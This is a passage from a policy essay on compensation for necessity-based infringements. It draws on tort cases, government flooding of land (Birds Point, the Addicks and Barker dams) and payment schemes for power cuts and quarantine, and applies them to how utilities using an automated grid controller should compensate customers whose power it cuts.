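Critics of this explanation say that a right to a cabin never included a right to keep out a freezing hiker, so the hiker has infringed nothing. They can still accept that the hiker owes the owner compensation on grounds of fairness, because the blizzard was the hiker's bad luck and the hiker shifted the resulting loss onto the owner. On either account, a utility can be right to cut the power but wrong to make the people who were cut off bear all the resulting losses.

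The Minnesota Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910). A steamship had finished unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing the ropes as they wore through. The waves threw it against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The court found that the crew had acted prudently but made the shipowner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock's expense. If the storm had simply blown the ship into the dock, the owner would have owed nothing. A dissenting judge thought that dock operators accept this risk when they do business with shipowners.

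Courts have been less generous to owners when officials act for the public. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), a homeowner sued San Francisco's chief magistrate, who had ordered the house blown up to stop a fire. The California Supreme Court held that necessity justified the order and that the magistrate owed nothing. An official who feared having to pay personally might let the city burn, which is a reason for the public to pay instead. A city can also pay more easily than a hiker can, because thousands of people benefit and each can contribute a little.

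These cases concern furniture, docks and houses, so they do not test whether compensation can justify a death. A dead patient's family may be owed payment, but the prospect of paying them does not make the death acceptable. A controller must not treat the availability of compensation as permission to break a fixed limit.

### Land that engineers chose to flood

On 2 May 2011, the US Army Corps of Engineers blew up part of the Birds Point levee in Missouri and flooded about 130,000 acres, mostly farmland. The river was threatening Cairo, Illinois, a town of fewer than 3,000 people, and putting pressure on levees elsewhere. Missouri had sued to stop the Corps, but the courts refused to intervene.

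The Corps had planned for this since 1928, the year after a catastrophic Mississippi flood, and had last used the floodway in 1937. Over the decades it had also bought flowage easements, or rights to flood land, across most of the area. This was as if Feinberg's hiker had paid the owner in advance. Later buyers could know about the easement and pay less for the land.

That does not settle every claim, because a payment from the 1930s might not cover the damage to a modern farm, and not every plot had an easement. Farmers sued, and in 2012 a federal judge dismissed their claims that the government had taken their property, reasoning that a single flood was not a taking. That December the Supreme Court weakened this kind of reasoning when it held in *Arkansas Game and Fish Commission v. United States* that temporary flooding by the government can be a taking.

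In Houston, the government had not paid in advance for the right to flood private land. The US Army Corps of Engineers built the Addicks and Barker dams in the 1940s to hold back water that would otherwise flood the city, but it bought only part of the land that the full reservoirs would cover. Developers later built homes on the rest. When Hurricane Harvey filled the reservoirs in August 2017, the water flooded thousands of them. In December 2019 a judge of the US Court of Federal Claims held that the government had taken a right to flood the upstream properties and owed compensation. The flooding resulted from the dams' design, as the Corps had understood for decades. The government appealed.

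Homes downstream flooded after the Corps opened the gates to protect the dams. In 2020 a different judge of the same court rejected those owners' claims, holding that they had no property right to perfect flood control. An appeals court reversed the decision in 2022 and sent the case back. For more than two years, owners on either side of the dams could not be sure that the law would treat them alike.

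The upstream ruling is the most relevant to an AI controller because people writing a priority rule, like people designing a dam, can work out years ahead whose property will bear the loss. A utility that programs a controller to cut the same feeders first cannot later describe the losses of customers on those feeders as an accident. As the Corps did at Birds Point, it should settle with the people affected beforehand, for instance through lower bills or free batteries.

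### Paying for power cuts and quarantine

Property law gives little help to a household that loses power for an evening, so compensation depends mostly on statutes, licences and contracts. British network companies make fixed payments to customers when a fault leaves them without power for longer than a set time. The Texas Supreme Court held in 2023 that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which protects it from many lawsuits over its handling of the 2021 storm. After the British power cut of 2019, companies paid into an industry scheme rather than directly to the people who had been cut off.

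If power cuts affect everyone equally, no compensation may be owed. If every home in a city loses power for an hour and receives $10, customers are paying themselves through their bills. But suppose the cuts were uneven, and the controller in the heatwave had cut power to the same 8,000 homes for four hours in a city of 100,000 homes. At $10 an hour, each of those homes would be owed $40, or $320,000 in all. Spread over every home in the city, that comes to $3.20 each, a small charge for avoiding a blackout.

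If a good log shows which homes lost power and for how long, the utility can credit their bills almost automatically, without asking anyone to apply. This matters because the people with the least time and money are often the least likely to claim. A separate process can handle larger losses, such as spoiled insulin. If a power station's owner caused the shortage by breaking its obligations, the utility can recover the money from the owner afterwards, but customers should not have to wait for that dispute to end.

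A flat hourly rate pays the same for an hour without power in a freezing house as for one on a mild evening. If the regulator sets it too low, it may also encourage utilities to cut power when they could buy more expensive supply. The rate should therefore rise with the length of the cut and be higher in dangerous temperatures.

The state owes more to someone in quarantine, because their confinement lasts for days and mainly benefits other people. Germany's Infection Protection Act replaces the lost earnings of people whom officials order into quarantine, and Taiwan paid a daily allowance. Neither payment implies that the order was wrong. If someone stayed at home because a tracking system mistook a neighbour's phone for a close contact, the state violated their right instead of justifiably infringing it. They should get their lost earnings, a corrected record and an admission of the error.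 It is convenient to pay both groups from the same fund, but the agency should count the wrongful cases separately so that engineers and regulators can see if the controller is getting worse.
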